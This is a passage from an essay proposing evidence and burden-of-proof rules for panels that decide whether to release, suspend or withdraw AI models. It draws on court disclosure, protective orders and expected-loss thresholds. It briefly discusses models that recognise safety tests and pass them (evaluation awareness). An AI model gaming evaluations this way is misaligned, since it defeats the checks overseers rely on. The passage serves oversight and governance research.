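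When a staff survey is offered as evidence about a model, the panel should see the exact questions, the original answers and any later changes, and should know whether the staff who answered stand to gain from a launch. Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6, which METR criticised, would have done badly by this standard.

Employees who pass on an AI tool's conclusion should be able to explain how they got it. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The court entered its own prompt into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. An employee who reports that an AI reviewer found no problems should supply the prompt, the model version and the results of several runs.

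### Unfavourable results and trade secrets

The developer holds most of the evidence for these checks, and the earlier worked example showed how much compulsory disclosure can help. Parties in civil cases mostly get the documents they ask for, but an opponent who doesn't know that a test exists can't ask for its results. Under *Brady v. Maryland* and later cases, American prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the defendant even if nobody requests it. A developer should have the same duty towards the opponent of a launch, and it should cover tests the developer abandoned halfway as well as tests the model failed.

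Grimm and Grossman expect judges to order early disclosure of AI evidence, and then give the other side time to investigate it and a chance to challenge it before trial. A company could similarly require the complete file two weeks before the hearing.

Some material needs protection, such as training methods or a transcript that explains how to make a weapon. The developer could black it out in the public version, as long as it lists each redaction with a reason and the adjudicator reads the full text. A redacted report can still disclose its weaknesses. The published version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions and lists, as one limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

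The opponent usually needs to see trade secrets too. Jessie Randazzo, a lawyer who supported Rule 707, asked the committee to address systems whose code and training data the other side can't examine. Courts often handle this with a *protective order*, which lets the other side use confidential material only for the case. In patent disputes, the order may limit access to outside lawyers and named experts, who read the source code on a computer with no internet connection.

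An order in an AI hearing could let the opponent's engineers run the model on the developer's premises but bar them from working on a rival model for a year. If the developer still refuses access, the panel should disregard any claim that depends on the withheld material.

### The threshold for withdrawal

Once the panel has weighed the evidence, it has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the chance that a system in use is unsafe. Let *H* be the extra loss from keeping an unsafe system instead of withdrawing it, and *B* the extra loss from withdrawing a safe one. Keeping the system has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and withdrawing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Withdrawal is therefore better when

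*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* is 9 and *B* is 1, the threshold is 10%, as in the earlier example of an interim suspension.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. This standard gives the best result only when the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. If keeping an unsafe system is nine times as harmful as withdrawing a safe one, a panel using this standard would still keep a system with a 40% chance of being unsafe. The expected loss from keeping it would be 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from withdrawing it.

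The threshold also affects who has to produce evidence. If one new model in five is unsafe and the same 10% threshold applies to releases, a new model stays unreleased until the developer produces evidence that lowers the probability that it is unsafe from 20% to 10%. The odds have to fall from 1:4 to 1:9, so the evidence must be 2.25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

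The earlier test, which most unsafe models also pass, falls short because its ratio is only 1.58 (0.95 / 0.60). Passing two such tests would lower the probability that the model is unsafe to 9% if the tests were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the other.

### Different thresholds and burdens for different decisions

The table uses invented losses to show how the threshold moves. Only the ratio between *H* and *B* matters.

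| Decision | *H* | *B* | Threshold | Who has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on the company's own servers | 19 | 1 | 5% | The developer |
| Release of the model's weights | 99 | 1 | 1% | The developer |
| Interim suspension | 9 | 1 | 10% | The critic, who needs only serious grounds |
| Permanent rollback | 9 | 3 | 25% | The developer, once the critic has identified a fault |
| Finding on the cause of an incident | 1 | 1 | 50% | Whoever makes the claim |
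| Dismissal of an employee after an incident | 1 | 9 | 90% | The company |

For releases, the threshold is the highest risk the panel should accept. It is lowest for releases of model weights because the developer can't recall them. The developer should bear the burden of proof because it holds the evidence and nobody depends on the model yet.

The panel has to decide on an interim suspension using whatever evidence is available that day. One harmful transcript that its staff can reproduce might be enough. Requiring at least that much protects the developer from a suspension based only on a competitor's claim to be worried.

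Permanent withdrawal costs customers more than suspension, since they have to rebuild whatever depended on the model. On these figures, a panel that put the risk at 15% would suspend the model, then restore it if the hearing produced no new evidence. These decisions are consistent because suspension is less disruptive than withdrawal and gives the panel time to examine the evidence properly. Restoring the model with fewer tools would often be better than either restoring it fully or withdrawing it permanently. Once a critic has shown a real fault, the developer should have to prove that its repair works, because a critic without the training records could seldom prove that it doesn't.

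Incident findings are different because they concern the past. Blaming the wrong cause and missing the right one may do about equal damage, so the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" is reasonable. If only the developer's logs could settle a point and those logs are missing, the panel should decide that point against the developer. The remedy can have its own threshold. A 20% chance that a faulty alert system contributed is enough to justify a cheap repair, even though it is too low for a finding of blame.

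People can't estimate risk precisely enough to apply thresholds of 1% or 5% reliably. In one of the debate experiments, even very confident judges were wrong 12% of the time. When a panel puts the risk at 5%, the true risk could easily be 12%, which is above the threshold for suspension. Until a panel has tested itself on models with planted flaws, it should leave a wide margin between its estimate and the threshold.

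### Whether an expert panel needs admission rules

Courts screen scientific evidence largely because jurors may give bad science too much weight. A panel of engineers can hear about a poor benchmark and discount it. Judges who sit without a jury often apply *Daubert* less strictly, and federal agencies can receive almost any relevant evidence in their formal hearings. Jon Polenberg objected that Rule 707 would make reliability a condition for admitting evidence rather than a matter of how much weight to give it. The committee's reporter replied that Rule 702 already sets that condition for expert testimony. That is a fair answer for jury trials, but it doesn't give an expert panel a reason to copy the rule.

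Strict exclusion could also do harm. The GPT-4o testers who felt that something was "slightly off" were right, but they had no tested method and no error rate, so a strict application of Rule 702 might well have excluded their opinion.

Expertise is only partial protection, though. In Murrie's study, forensic experts rated the same offenders differently depending on which side they thought had hired them. A panel could admit all evidence but have each side attach a page answering Rule 702's four questions for each important piece. Neither side could then meet its burden with evidence that lacked a foundation, but the panel could still treat it as a lead and order a test.

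The panel should not relax its standards for a critic's evidence out of caution. The 10% threshold is already set low because keeping an unsafe system is nine times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, so looser rules for critics would count the same caution twice. A failure that anyone can reproduce deserves more weight than a clean test run because it is more informative, but an unsupported rumour does not.
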